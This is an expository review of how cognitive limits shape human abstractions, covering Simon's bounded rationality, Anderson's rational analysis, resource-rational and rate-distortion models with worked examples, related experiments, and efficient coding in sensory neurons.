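# How cognitive limits shape human concepts and task representations

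## Cognitive limits and resource-rational explanation

A representation is what a mind or machine encodes about a situation and uses to think or act. Human representations leave out most of the situation. Someone who thinks "dog" omits the animal's breed, colour and name, and someone planning a walk across a room probably ignores half the furniture. An abstraction is a representation that treats different situations as the same by leaving out some of their differences. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have spent some seventy years studying why people's abstractions keep some details and drop others. One family of answers treats these abstractions as sensible uses of a limited mind.

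Maps also leave out details their users don't need. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) compare a satellite photograph of Princeton, New Jersey, with two maps of the town, one for cyclists and one for drivers. Each map shows only a small part of what is in the photograph, and the parts differ because cyclists and drivers need different information. They also cite a Jorge Luis Borges story about cartographers who want a perfect map, which has to be as large as the country and is therefore useless.

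One reason a driving map would leave out footpaths is that cars cannot use them. Drivers would not miss them even if the map were enormous. The names of small side streets would sometimes help a driver, but the mapmaker leaves them out because the sheet is full.

The same two explanations apply to mental representations. On the world explanation, few distinctions matter for people's goals in the environments where they live, so the mind omits the rest. On the limits explanation, further distinctions would help, but the mind lacks the capacity to represent them. Both explanations can be true of one map or concept, but a particular omission can be tested by checking whether the missing distinction returns when capacity increases, as a detail might return to a map drawn on a larger sheet.

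### Bounded rationality

The limits explanation took its modern form in economics. Mid-twentieth-century economists commonly assumed that a chooser knows the options, can rank every outcome and can calculate which option is best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon called for replacing this assumption with one that fits what organisms can find out and compute. He saw no evidence that people facing choices of any complexity do the calculations that the classical theory requires. He proposed treating limits on computing as givens of the problem, alongside facts about the outside world. Part of what theorists call the environment, he wrote, may lie "within the skin" of the organism. He added that an organism may deliberately simplify its model of a situation so that it can compute with it. This approach is usually called bounded rationality, meaning rational choice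 within limits on knowledge and computation.

Simon's examples are abstractions in the sense above. Someone selling a house may count any offer of $15,000 or more as acceptable and anything lower as unacceptable. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 then fall into the same class. This is reasonable because offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. In chess, a player can look for positions that are clearly won and then for a move that leads only to those, without grading every position on a fine scale. Simon tried this on two middle-game positions. Sixteen moves, eight by each side, give roughly 10²⁴ legal continuations, but he needed to examine fewer than 100. This rough count from two positions suggests how much search a coarse classification can avoid, though it doesn't establish how chess players think.

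Simon allowed that the approximations organisms use might be poor, even for minds as limited as theirs. Later writers have taken his idea in several directions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* now applies the term to a wide range of accounts that depart from perfect rationality. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) describes two main lines of work. Simon's followers studied simple rules of thumb, or heuristics, that work well in particular environments, and Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's followers catalogued the systematic errors that heuristics produce. Lieder and Griffiths complain that work of the second kind often invokes limits without specifying them. Infinitely many mental mechanisms are "bounded", so calling one bounded explains very little.

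Simon also gave the best-known illustration of how the environment can explain complex behavior. In his chapter *The Psychology of Thinking*, he describes an ant crossing a beach. The ant's path is irregular and hard to describe, but its complexity comes from the surface of the beach. The ant has a general sense of where home is and deals with each pebble as it comes. Simon hypothesizes that people are also quite simple as behaving systems, and that most of the apparent complexity of their behavior reflects their environment.

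He qualified this by counting the contents of a person's memory as part of the environment to which the person adapts. In 1955 he had counted some limits of the body as part of "the environment", and in the later chapter he added a lifetime of knowledge. The border between world and mind is partly the theorist's choice, so arguments about whether the world or the mind explains a concept can become arguments about where to draw that border.

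### Rational analysis

John Anderson, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to explain as much of cognition as he could by the structure of the environment. In *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990), he set out a method called rational analysis and applied it to memory, categorisation, causal inference and problem solving. In its six steps, the theorist specifies the goals of the cognitive system, builds a formal model of the environment to which it is adapted, makes the fewest possible assumptions about computational limits, derives the best behaviour under those assumptions, compares it with experimental results, and starts again if the match is bad. The abstract of a companion article, *Is human cognition adaptive?*, states that the predictions come from the statistical structure of the environment, not the assumed structure of the mind.

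Rational analysis worked well in some domains. Lieder and Griffiths cite findings of near-optimal performance in perception, motor control and statistical learning under natural conditions. Rational analysis also offered new explanations for some apparent errors, because people in the laboratory may be following habits that suit a different environment or pursuing goals that the experimenter did not intend. But it cannot explain errors caused by a shortage of memory or time, since it assumes almost no such shortage.

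Anderson's rational analysis still allows for cognitive limits, at its third step. *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman, 2015) cites his own model of categorisation as an example. An ideal learner would weigh every possible way of grouping the objects it has seen. That takes far too much computation, so Anderson's model processes the objects one at a time and keeps only one grouping as it goes. Griffiths and two other colleagues later replaced the single grouping with a sample of groupings. The model comes close to the ideal when the sample is large, but a small sample produces order effects, meaning that the final categories depend on which objects came first. If the order carries no information, these effects must come from the learner, because the objects are the same in any order.

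Griffiths and colleagues also note that Anderson's programme has no rule for when to stop revising. This would worry critics of rational models, because a theorist who may keep adjusting the assumed goals and environment until the predictions fit will eventually fit almost any data.

### The resource-rational formula

Resource-rational analysis, which Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman named and laid out in 2015, keeps Anderson's optimisation and accounts for Simon's limits from the start. A resource-rational mind makes the best use of limited time, memory and computation. The theorist first describes the problem and its ideal solution without those limits, then models the mind's computation as a set of elementary operations that each use some of these resources. The theorist works out which procedure built from those operations best balances accuracy against resource use, tests it against human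 behaviour, and revises.

The idea has a precedent in artificial intelligence called bounded optimality. A program is bounded-optimal for a given machine if no other program that the machine could run would do better. Lieder and Griffiths carry this over to people. In slightly simplified notation, the best heuristic h* for a brain B is

h* = argmax over h in H_B of { E[u(result)] − E[cost(h)] }

The resource-rational heuristic is the one, among all those this brain can run (the set H_B), that maximizes the expected utility of the result minus the expected cost of the computation. Utility, u, measures how good a result is, and E stands for an average over what might happen. The cost depends on how long the heuristic takes, which mental resources it uses, and what else the person could have done with them.

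Suppose a shopper can compare every product on the shelf or take the first acceptable one. Comparing yields a product worth 10 but takes effort equivalent to 6, for a net value of 4. Taking the first acceptable one yields 8 and takes effort equivalent to 1, for a net value of 7, so it is the better choice. If thinking took a tenth of the effort, comparing would net 9.4 and taking the first acceptable one 7.9, so the shopper should compare. Only the effort of thinking has changed, so the shopper's cognitive limits explain why they originally ignored the differences between products. But if the products were nearly identical and comparing yielded only 8.1, it would net 7.5 even with the reduced effort, and taking the first acceptable one would still be better. In that case, the environment mostly explains the choice, because the shopper had little to gain from comparing.

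The formula therefore allows for both explanations. The environment and the person's goals determine the utilities, and the limits enter through the cost and the set H_B. Lieder and Griffiths consider several limits. A mind can perform only certain operations, which include recalling a fact but not applying Bayes' theorem, and each operation takes time while the world keeps changing. Attention is limited, and so is working memory, which keeps information ready for use over a few seconds. Its capacity, the most information it can hold at once, is small, although people can fit more in by storing several items as one chunk.

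Griffiths and colleagues describe a surprising result of this reasoning, from an analysis of a decision-maker who judges options by imagining possible outcomes, one sample at a time. If sampling took no time or effort, the best policy would be to draw infinitely many samples and always choose the better option. The best number falls as each sample takes more time or effort, and it is close to one over a wide range of realistic values. A person who decides on one sample will choose each option about as often as it is the right one. Psychologists call this probability matching, and by the classical standard it is a mistake.

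Lieder and Griffiths propose that evolution, development and learning solve the formula, rather than people solving it in their heads, which would use more mental resources than it saved. They expect the solutions to be imperfect because these processes are also limited. They think it is "too early to know" how resource-rational people are, and they offer the approach as a method for building models.

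That modesty leaves room for the complaint about Anderson's programme, since a theorist can adjust costs as easily as goals. They reply with a stopping rule, under which a theorist who has made a reasonable attempt to model the limits from independent evidence may accept a large remaining gap between model and behaviour. At least one such gap seems to exist. When people earn rewards for correctly judging whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, they collect more evidence before answering than would maximise their rate of reward. Limits that only forced people to hurry would make them collect too little.

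### Measuring distinctions and describing tasks

To test either explanation one has to count distinctions, and information theory supplies the unit. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The entropy of a variable X is the average number of bits needed to settle its value:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

If a town has four equally common kinds of street (busy roads, quiet roads, footpaths and steps), the kind of a randomly chosen street has an entropy of 2 bits. Entropy is lower when the outcomes are not equally likely. If nine in ten streets are open to cars, whether a given street is open to cars has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because the answer is nearly always yes.

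Mutual information is how many bits knowing one variable tells, on average, about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Go back to the four equally common kinds of street and draw a map with one symbol for both kinds of road and another for both footpaths and steps. The symbol tells its reader 1 of the 2 bits. If a careless printer swaps the two symbols on 11 per cent of the streets, the mutual information falls to about half a bit. Entropy, in these terms, measures how much there is to know about the environment, and a capacity limit puts a ceiling on the mutual information between the environment and what the mind encodes. Neither quantity takes account of which distinctions are worth having. For that one needs a description of the task.

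The standard description is the Markov decision process, a formal task made of states, actions, the probabilities of what each action leads to, and rewards. For someone crossing a town, the state is the junction where they stand, the action is the street they take, and the transition probabilities say where they are likely to end up. The value of a state is the total reward that a person can expect from there on. Ho and colleagues write it, for a plan π, as

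V(s) = U(s) + Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

Here U(s) is the reward for being in state s, π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in that state under the plan, and P(s′|s,a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The value of a state is its own reward plus the average value of the next state.

Suppose a traveller loses one point for every moment away from home, and the way home crosses a drawbridge that is up half the time. The expected value of trying the bridge until it is down is V = −1 + ½·0 + ½·V, so V = −2. This is better than a detour that takes away three points. If the bridge is up three-quarters of the time, the value of trying it falls to −4 and the detour is better. It is therefore worth representing how often the bridge is up, but not the colour of its railings, which has no effect on which route is better.

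Planning researchers have usually taken a task's states and transitions as given and studied how people search through them. Ho and colleagues instead model people as choosing what to include in their representation of the task, an idea they call value-guided construal.

### Telling the two explanations apart

*Models of Environment* (2016), a chapter on Simon's methods, describes the mind's inner architecture as what remains the same across many environments. This suggests two experiments. The first would limit people's capacity without changing the environment, by giving them less time or a list of digits to remember while they work, and test whether their representations become coarser. The second would keep the same people and change which distinctions are useful.

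*Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulation that kept the grid, start and goal the same and varied the search procedure. Two systematic procedures found the goal with less work when they could head first for a point halfway along. A random walk needed more work with the halfway point, because it would often have reached the goal by a route that missed that point. The best way to divide the task therefore depends on the search procedure as well as the layout of the grid. Because the simulation tested algorithms, it doesn't show how much the way people divide tasks depends on their own cognitive limits.

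An experiment that varies cognitive capacity is more informative than one that varies the environment. If people's representations change when the environment does, both explanations remain possible, since the resource-rational formula also includes the environment. A change that follows capacity, with environment and goals held fixed, is evidence that limits shape the representations. *Rationality the Fast and Frugal Way*, a handbook chapter on heuristics, compares mind and environment to the blades of a pair of scissors: looking at one blade does not explain how they cut. That is fair, but researchers can still vary capacity and environment separately.

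A failure to find any effect of capacity is harder to interpret. The extra load may have been too light to matter. If evolution and years of learning optimised people's representations to suit their limits, as Lieder and Griffiths suppose, those representations might not change during an hour in a laboratory. A driver who learned from small maps may keep ignoring side streets after getting a large one. Researchers can instead compare groups whose capacities have long differed, such as children and adults, but these groups have usually had different experience of the world as well.

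## How the cost of information makes representations coarser

The resource-rational formula does not specify the cost of thinking. One common way to define it is as a fixed cost for every bit of information that a person's action depends on. Researchers can then calculate which distinctions are worth keeping at each cost per bit. The mathematics comes from rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory used to calculate how much accuracy must be lost when fewer bits are available.

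### Trading accuracy for bits

Claude Shannon developed the theory for communication channels that cannot carry everything sent through them. Let X be the original signal and X̂ the version that arrives, and let d(x,x̂) be the penalty for receiving x̂ when the sender meant x. The rate-distortion function is the smallest mutual information that keeps the average penalty at or below some level D:

R(D) = min I(X;X̂), subject to E[d(X,X̂)] ≤ D

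The printer of the two-symbol street map swapped the symbols on 11 per cent of the streets, which left about half a bit of information per street. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong symbol, R(0.11), the least information per street that can keep the average penalty to 0.11, is also about half a bit. So no other map with so little information could contain fewer errors.

Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues (2015), in *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making*, apply this to choice. The signal becomes the state of the world, w, the received version becomes the action, a, and a utility U(w,a) replaces the penalty. The decision-maker maximises

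E[U(w,a)] − (1/β) I(W;A)

where 1/β is the price of a unit of information. The mutual information I(W;A) is zero for someone who does the same thing whatever happens. The solution is

p(a|w) = p(a) exp(βU(w,a)) / Z(w)

Here p(a) is how often the person takes action a across all states, which can be thought of as a habit, and Z(w) makes the probabilities add up to one. The exponential shifts probability from the habit towards actions with high reward in the current state. When β is close to zero, using information is penalized heavily, so the person follows the habit in every state. When β is very large, the person takes the best action for each state.

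The habit p(a) is an average of the responses p(a|w), so a computer has to start with a guess and recalculate each from the other until they stop changing. This requires evaluating every action in every state, so here too the solution more plausibly comes from learning or evolution than from mental calculation.

### An example with four states

Suppose a visitor to the town has to say what kind of street they are on, and the four kinds (busy roads, quiet roads, footpaths and steps) are equally common. Naming the exact kind earns a reward of 1 and requires 2 bits of information. Correctly saying only whether it is a road or a path, counting steps as paths, earns 0.8 and requires 1 bit. Always saying "road" requires no information and is right half the time, so it earns 0.4 on average.

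| Policy | Average payoff | Bits | Net at 0.1 per bit | Net at 0.3 per bit | Net at 0.5 per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the exact kind | 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Say "road" or "path" correctly | 0.8 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Always say "road" | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Among these three fixed policies, exact naming is best when information costs less than 0.2 per bit, the two-way division is best from 0.2 to 0.4, and ignoring the street is best above that. The streets and payoffs stay the same, so the coarser division becomes better only because the cost of information rises.

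The formula also allows policies that make occasional mistakes, and these do better. For a price of λ per bit, the exponential equals 2 to the power U/λ. At a price of 0.3, the visitor is about 6.3 times as likely to give the right pair as the wrong one, and so is right 86 per cent of the time. This takes only 0.43 bits and nets 0.56, compared with 0.5 for getting the pair right every time. Even at a price of 0.5, the best policy names the right pair three times in four, using about 0.19 bits. However high the price, the visitor uses some information about the street. The switch from four names to two is still abrupt, with the information used falling from roughly 1.4 bits to 0.6 at a price of about 0.21.

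A model from Genewein and colleagues gives a reason to penalize each bit of information. A decision-maker draws candidate actions from habit and rejects them until one is good enough, and the average number of draws rises at least exponentially with the number of bits. If the visitor guesses names at random and checks each one, an exact name takes four draws on average and a correct pair takes two. If we penalize draws instead of bits, exact naming is best only while the penalty per draw is below 0.1, and the pairs are best from 0.1 to 0.4. Both penalties are reasonable, and raising either one makes the representation coarser, but the changes happen at different points.

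### Which states merge

Genewein and colleagues simulated a shop's recommender system that receives one of thirteen purchases and suggests another product. The best match for each purchase scores 3, the best-seller in its category scores 2.2, and the best-seller in a broader category scores 1.6. When the penalty on using information is very high, the system makes the same recommendation to everyone. As the penalty falls, the system moves through the category best-sellers to specific matches, mostly in sudden steps. Between steps, it keeps the same set of recommendations but chooses among them less randomly. However, the programmers had built the categories into the scores, so the penalty only determined which of these existing groupings the system used.

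In another of their simulations, the groupings had to form in perception. A predator meets animals of nine sizes, three each of insects, rodents and big cats. It can ambush the other animal, sneak up on it, flee or use some more specialised ways of hunting. The simulation applies separate penalties to information used in perception and in action. When the penalties are low, the best perceptual code uses about 2 bits. It distinguishes each size of insect, but groups all the rodents together and all the cats together. When the penalty on action becomes high, insects and rodents also merge, leaving two categories, prey and predator.

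The two kinds of merging have different explanations. The predator should flee from all big cats, so it gains nothing by telling them apart, and even a tiny penalty on information is enough to merge them. This is the world explanation, which here includes the predator's goals. The limits explanation applies to insects and rodents, because the difference between them is useful and the predator loses it only when the penalty for using it is too high.

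The same approach works for routes. In *A space of goals*, Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues (2022) liken acting without information about one's location to following a compass bearing, because a traveller who always heads north need not know which junction they have reached. If information is hard enough to process, a longer route with few decisions can be better than a shorter, more complicated one.

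### Can a cost term explain anything?

The complaint that theorists can adjust costs until they fit the data also applies to information costs. *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty* defines bounded-rational choice in a way that allows cost functions other than mutual information. If any cost function were allowed, a theorist could assign zero cost to whatever people did and an enormous cost to everything else, which would make people optimal by construction.

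Insisting on mutual information helps, but only if the utilities are fixed too. Suppose an experimenter records how often people take each action in each state, and then sets

U(w,a) = (1/β) ln [p(a|w) / p(a)]

Putting this into the solution exactly reproduces the recorded behaviour. Random button-pressing would pass as optimal, and so would consistently preferring the worst option. A good fit is therefore weak evidence when the theorist has inferred the utilities from the same choices.

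Experimenters can measure or manipulate information costs. They can pay people known amounts, which establishes the utilities at least roughly. They can then estimate a person's limits on separate trials, or change the limits and predict which way behaviour will shift. Some experiments on information costs do this.

### Varying what people can take in

The clearest case is an experiment in *Analyzing Abstraction and Hierarchical Decision-Making in Absolute Identification by Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Lindig-León, Gottwald and Braun, 2019). Eleven people, one of them the lead author, watched half-second videos in which some of the dots traced an ellipse. There were twelve ellipses, from nearly a line to nearly a circle. To report the shape, participants could press one of twelve narrow buttons, one of six wider buttons, or one of three very wide buttons. A correct answer earned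 1 point on a narrow button, 0.8 on a wider one and 0.6 on a very wide one. A wrong answer earned nothing.

The experimenters used three levels of visual noise and two time limits for responding, 5 seconds and 450 milliseconds. Each person completed 600 trials in each of the six conditions. A simple computer program could identify every ellipse from the same videos, so even the noisiest videos contained the answer, and people's difficulty was in extracting it. Everyone completed the conditions in the same order, from easiest to hardest, so practice should have reduced the predicted effect, although tiredness could have increased it.

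As the task became harder, people moved to the wider buttons. The mutual information between ellipse and response fell with more noise and less time, but average earnings fell only slightly. The study meets the standard because the payoffs were known in advance and the experimenters changed the limits directly. The predictions were also falsifiable, and some failed. Participants achieved only about 70 per cent of the gain over uninformed guessing that was possible with the information they used. They did much better with additional information, gaining 0.22 points for each extra bit in the easier conditions, close to the optimum of 0.21.

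Participants' mistakes also tended to be close to the right answer. The basic model doesn't predict this, because near misses and wild guesses both scored zero. Two models of noisy perception, in which people see a blurred version of the shape and choose the best button for it, predicted the responses better than the other models Lindig-León and colleagues tried. Neither model needs a penalty for each bit of information. I think the ellipse results are good evidence that tighter limits make people choose coarser categories, but much weaker evidence that mutual information is the right measure of the limit.

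Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, tested the prediction that people with too little capacity for a task err toward their habitual response. They call the mutual information between states and actions "policy complexity", and reducing it to stay within a person's capacity "policy compression". In a task with three pictures and three keys, for example, the first key might be right for two of the pictures and the second key for the third. Because two pictures share a key, perfect performance takes only 0.92 bits, compared with 1.58 if each picture had its own key. Someone without even that much capacity should press the first key, the habitual response, too often when the third picture appears. A standard learning model that doesn't penalize information use also makes mistakes, but it spreads them evenly over the wrong keys.

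Lai and Gershman recruited 200 people online for three tasks of this kind. They matched the average and maximum rewards across conditions in each task so that differences in motivation would not explain the results. People favoured the keys they pressed most often overall, especially when several pictures shared a correct key. Time pressure made their choices depend even less on the picture and increased the bias towards common keys. Models without a penalty for complexity, including one with a separate working memory, could not reproduce the pattern. The time-pressure result meets the standard because it follows a change in people's resources. However, it concerns how people act, and someone in a hurry may recognise the picture and still press the usual key.

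### Generalisation and the cost of errors

The price of information may also explain a regularity in how people and animals generalise. In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed that the chance of treating one stimulus like another falls exponentially with the distance between them in a "psychological space", where similar things lie close together. Sims (2018), in *Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception*, derives this from rate-distortion theory. Shepard's measure of generalisation compares how often people confuse two stimuli with how often they identify each correctly:

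G = √[ p(x̂|x) p(x|x̂) / ( p(x|x) p(x̂|x̂) ) ]

In an optimal channel, each of these probabilities has the same form as the solution above, with a cost of error L in place of utility. The habits and the scaling terms cancel. If confusing x with x̂ costs as much as the reverse, and correct answers cost nothing, what remains is

G = exp(s L(x,x̂))

where s is a negative number that depends on the channel's capacity. If an error of cost 1 has a generalisation strength of one half, an error of cost 2 has a strength of one quarter.

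Sims fitted the model to published experiments on tastes, colours, musical timbres and other stimuli, and found almost perfect exponential curves. But he had estimated the penalty for each error from the same confusions that the curves describe, so the objection about inferred utilities applies to these fits. He also found the exponential shape in JPEG, a method of compressing image files, where he could read the penalties from the algorithm, so the shape isn't specific to human minds. *Measurement invariance explains the universal law of generalization for psychological perception* (Frank, 2018) derives the curve without relying on information theory. It uses a few invariances, which are properties that stay the same under changes such as shifting a scale.

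Sims's test of the curve's steepness is more demanding. In a 1955 experiment, listeners identified spoken consonants at six levels of background noise. Sims assumed that the noise changed how much information got through but not how serious each confusion was. He could then predict the slope at each noise level without fitting another parameter, and his predictions were close to the observed slopes. This meets the standard for a manipulated limit, although loud noise can destroy information before it reaches the listener. In the ellipse experiment, a computer program was used to rule out this problem.

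He also reanalysed an experiment in which people judged the loudness of tones. When overestimates lost more points than underestimates, the penalties inferred from people's confusions became lopsided in the same way. Because the experimenter had changed the payoffs, the result shows that what people confuse depends partly on the penalties for their mistakes, but it doesn't measure the cost of information.

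### Varying the precision a task needs

A representation may be coarse because the task requires little information. In a 2020 experiment by Yeon and Rahnev, people briefly saw an array of circles in four colours and picked the most common colour from two or four options. Their choices fitted a model in which only the colour that seems most common reaches the decision stage. Under this model, someone who mistakes green for the most common colour and then has to choose between white and red must guess. In this task, though, keeping some information about the other colours would have helped.

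Lee, Turek and Tanrıkulu (2025), in *Beyond Suboptimality*, suspected that people dropped the other colours because the most common one was always among the options, so they added trials that left it out. In their first experiment, 30 students saw 49 circles for half a second, with 16 in one colour and 11 in each of the others. The winner-only model still fit best, but not by enough to distinguish it from models that kept two colours or all four. The change was weak because the three less common colours were equally frequent, so choosing between them had no right answer. As later experiments required more information about the other colours, the model that kept two colours fit best, and then the one that kept all four.

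Lee and colleagues used the four-option trials, where all the models predict the same response, to estimate how well each person saw the colours. They then compared the models on the two-option trials, which avoided circular fitting. The results are evidence against a fixed limit of one colour per decision. They are consistent with people keeping extra information only when it is worth the effort, but the experimenters changed how useful the information was without changing how much effort it took to keep. Effort is still the natural explanation for Yeon and Rahnev's finding, because people there seem to have dropped information that would have improved their answers.

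Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, let people choose how precise their readings were. Seventy participants played an alchemy game in which they changed the temperature, colour or weight of a flask and watched for effects on other flasks. At each step they could take a coarse, medium or fine reading. Afterwards they used what they had learned to bring flasks to target values. They chose medium readings 43 per cent of the time, fine 38 per cent and coarse 19 per cent. Over the four tasks, the share of medium readings rose from 35 to 46 per cent, while the share of coarse ones fell from 25 to 17 per cent. People who used medium readings more also reached more goals, although the correlation was modest (r = 0.24).

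Dai and colleagues rightly conclude that people were not simply minimising cost, since that would have led them to choose coarse readings. But the information-cost objective also weighs usefulness, so it can favour a middle level of detail. More importantly, the game made fine readings noisier than medium ones, so a player with unlimited memory and attention might have avoided them too. People also took about the same time to decide whichever reading they chose. The study neither measured nor varied a mental cost, so it doesn't meet the standard. A version with equally reliable readings, played with and without a list of digits to remember, would come closer to meeting it.

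## How the senses are tuned to natural signals under limited capacity

Researchers can measure the physical limits of sensory neurons directly, whereas they usually have to infer people's capacity from behaviour when studying concepts and choices. A neuron's responses have a minimum and maximum strength, and random fluctuations make similar responses hard to tell apart, so the neuron can signal only a limited number of different levels. Efficient coding is the hypothesis that sensory systems use these limited signals in the way that best represents the stimuli an animal normally encounters.

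### Fewer impulses for common signals

In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, the physiologist Horace Barlow (1961) asked what the relays between the sense organs and the brain are for. The idea he discussed at most length was that they remove redundancy, the part of a message that its receiver could have predicted. A morning paper, for example, doesn't report that the sun set last night, because readers already assume it did. Barlow measured messages by the number of nerve impulses they use, so the best code uses the fewest impulses for the most common inputs.

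Suppose two fibres, A and B, enter a relay and two fibres leave it. Neither input fires in 80 per cent of moments, A fires alone in 10 per cent, both fire in 9 per cent, and B fires alone in 1 per cent. Copying the inputs takes an average of 0.29 impulses per moment. Another code sends no impulses when neither input fires, one on the first output when A fires alone, one on the second when both fire, and one on each output when B fires alone. This code averages 0.21 impulses per moment and loses no information. Its first output fires exactly when A and B differ, so using fewer impulses has produced a signal for a relation between the inputs.

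Natural images allow large savings of this kind because neighbouring points usually look alike. Atick (1992), in *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?*, cites television engineers of the 1950s who put the redundancy of images well above 90 per cent. He also cites estimates that the eye's light receptors collect more than 5 million bits per second, while people can take in only 40 or 50. These figures are old and rough, but even if 99 per cent of the data were redundant, removing all the redundancy would still leave about a thousand times more than people can take in. Later stages must therefore also discard information that is not redundant.

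### The best response curve for one neuron

Barlow considered limits on the number of nerve fibres, time intervals and impulses. Later work often starts from the limited range of a neuron's responses, and the best code under that limit is easy to derive.

Let c be the contrast at some point, meaning how much brighter or darker it is than its surroundings, and let p(c) be how common each contrast is. The neuron's response is r = g(c), which rises from 0 to a maximum of r_max. Assume that noise adds a small fluctuation of the same size to every response. The mutual information between response and contrast is then the entropy of the response, H(R), minus the uncertainty due to noise, which is the same for every response curve. The best curve therefore maximises H(R), and the entropy of a bounded response is greatest when all its values are equally common. Each small step in the response must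 then cover an equal share of the contrasts, so dr/r_max = p(c) dc, and

g(c) = r_max ∫ p(c′) dc′, taken over all contrasts c′ up to c

The response curve follows the cumulative distribution of the input, so the response to a contrast is the maximum response multiplied by the fraction of contrasts at or below that contrast. The curve is steepest where contrasts are most common and almost flat where they are rare. *Information Maximization in Single Neurons* gives the same rule for neurons that signal by their firing rate.

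Suppose a neuron has four distinguishable responses and its environment contains eight equally frequent contrasts, most of them low and one very high: 2, 4, 6, 8, 9, 14, 18 and 38 per cent. The table compares two such neurons, one that divides the range from 0 to 40 per cent into equal steps and one that follows the cumulative distribution of the contrasts.

| Response | Contrasts with equal steps | Contrasts with the cumulative curve |
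|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 9 | 2, 4 |
| 2 | 14, 18 | 6, 8 |
| 3 | none | 9, 14 |
| 4 | 38 | 18, 38 |

The equal steps carry 1.3 bits, because the neuron never uses one of its four responses and gives another to five of the eight contrasts. The cumulative curve carries 2 bits, the most that four responses can carry. To do this, it gives contrasts of 18 and 38 per cent the same response, although they differ more than any other neighbouring pair. The response is an abstraction in this report's sense, and it is coarsest where the signals are sparse.

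This grouping depends on both the environment and the neuron. Suppose the neuron's cut-offs are at 5, 8.5 and 16 per cent, and mist halves every contrast. Five of the eight contrasts now fall below the lowest cut-off, and the neuron carries only 1.55 bits until the cut-offs move down. If the air stays clear but the neuron gains four more responses, each contrast can have its own response, so 18 and 38 per cent no longer share one.

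### Contrast in the fly's eye

Laughlin (1981), in *A Simple Coding Procedure Enhances a Neuron's Information Capacity*, tested the rule on neurons just behind the light receptors in the fly's compound eye. He scanned dry woodland and lakeside vegetation to measure how often each contrast occurred, then recorded the neurons' responses to sudden increases and decreases in light. The responses lay close to the cumulative distribution of contrasts in the scenes.

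The prediction is strong because Laughlin derived it from the scenes rather than from the neurons' responses. But he compared only one kind of neuron with one set of scenes, in light bright enough that noise mattered little. He also did not vary the neuron's response range, so the result shows a good match to the environment but not what would happen if that range were narrower or wider.

### Neighbouring signals and dim light

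Two neurons that respond to neighbouring points can waste capacity even if each has the ideal response curve, because their signals carry some of the same information. Atick works through a case in which the two signals have equal variance and a known correlation. Recoding them as a sum and a difference removes the correlation. If the correlation is 0.8 and each signal has a variance of 1, the sum and difference, each divided by √2, have variances of 1.8 and 0.2.

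Neighbouring points in a scene tend to be similar, so an animal with only one neuron for two of them would reconstruct them most accurately from their sum. It would lose the small difference between them, which a second neuron could encode. If neighbouring points tended to be opposites, the difference would be the better signal to keep. The statistics of the scene therefore determine which distinctions are most useful to encode, and the number of neurons limits how many can be encoded.

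Atick and his colleague Norman Redlich applied this reasoning to the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Any image is a sum of patterns of light and dark stripes, some broad and some fine. A pattern's spatial frequency, f, is how many stripes fit into a given angle of view. In natural scenes, the average power of a pattern falls as 1/f², so fine patterns are much weaker than broad ones. To remove the correlations between neighbouring points, the retina should amplify each pattern in proportion to its frequency:

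K(f) ∝ f

In natural images, doubling the spatial frequency cuts the power to a quarter. Doubling the amplification multiplies power by four, so if the retina amplifies each frequency in proportion to that frequency, all frequencies leave it with equal power. At high light levels, where noise is small, measured retinal responses do rise with frequency over the lower part of the range. Retinal cells produce this rise by subtracting the light in a surrounding ring from the light at the centre, which cancels whatever the two have in common.

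This code would work badly in dim light, because the fine patterns are already weak and amplifying them would mostly amplify noise. Redundancy becomes useful instead, since averaging neighbouring points that should look alike separates the signal from random fluctuations. As expected, recordings from cats and measurements in macaques show that sensitivity peaks at middle spatial frequencies in bright light. As the light dims, the peak disappears and the visual system mainly passes broad patterns.

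The objects in the scene can be the same in both cases, so their statistics alone can't explain the change. The change isn't a clean test of the animal's own limits either, because light arrives in random packets, and in dim conditions there are too few for any eye to see fine detail reliably. *The role of sensory adaptation in the retina* distinguishes constraints imposed by the stimulus from those imposed by the organism, such as the number and accuracy of its cells, and the noise in dim light belongs partly to each kind.

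### Codes with few active neurons

Barlow pointed out that a larger population of cells can carry the same information with fewer impulses, so the visual cortex can compress its input even though it has far more cells than the nerve that supplies it. He speculated that at the highest level a single active cell, out of perhaps a million, might represent the whole sensory situation at any instant. He compared this to how much a skilled writer can evoke with a few words from a large vocabulary.

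Bruno Olshausen and David Field made a less extreme version precise in 1996, with a model of natural photographs. It describes each image patch as a weighted sum of elementary patterns φᵢ, and adjusts the patterns and the weights aᵢ to minimise

Σ (image − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σ S(aᵢ)

The first term is the error in reconstructing the patch. The function S penalises activity, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Neuroscientists call the result a sparse code because only a few weights are large for any one patch. The learned patterns were small, oriented bars and edges, similar to the stimuli that drive many cells in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes.

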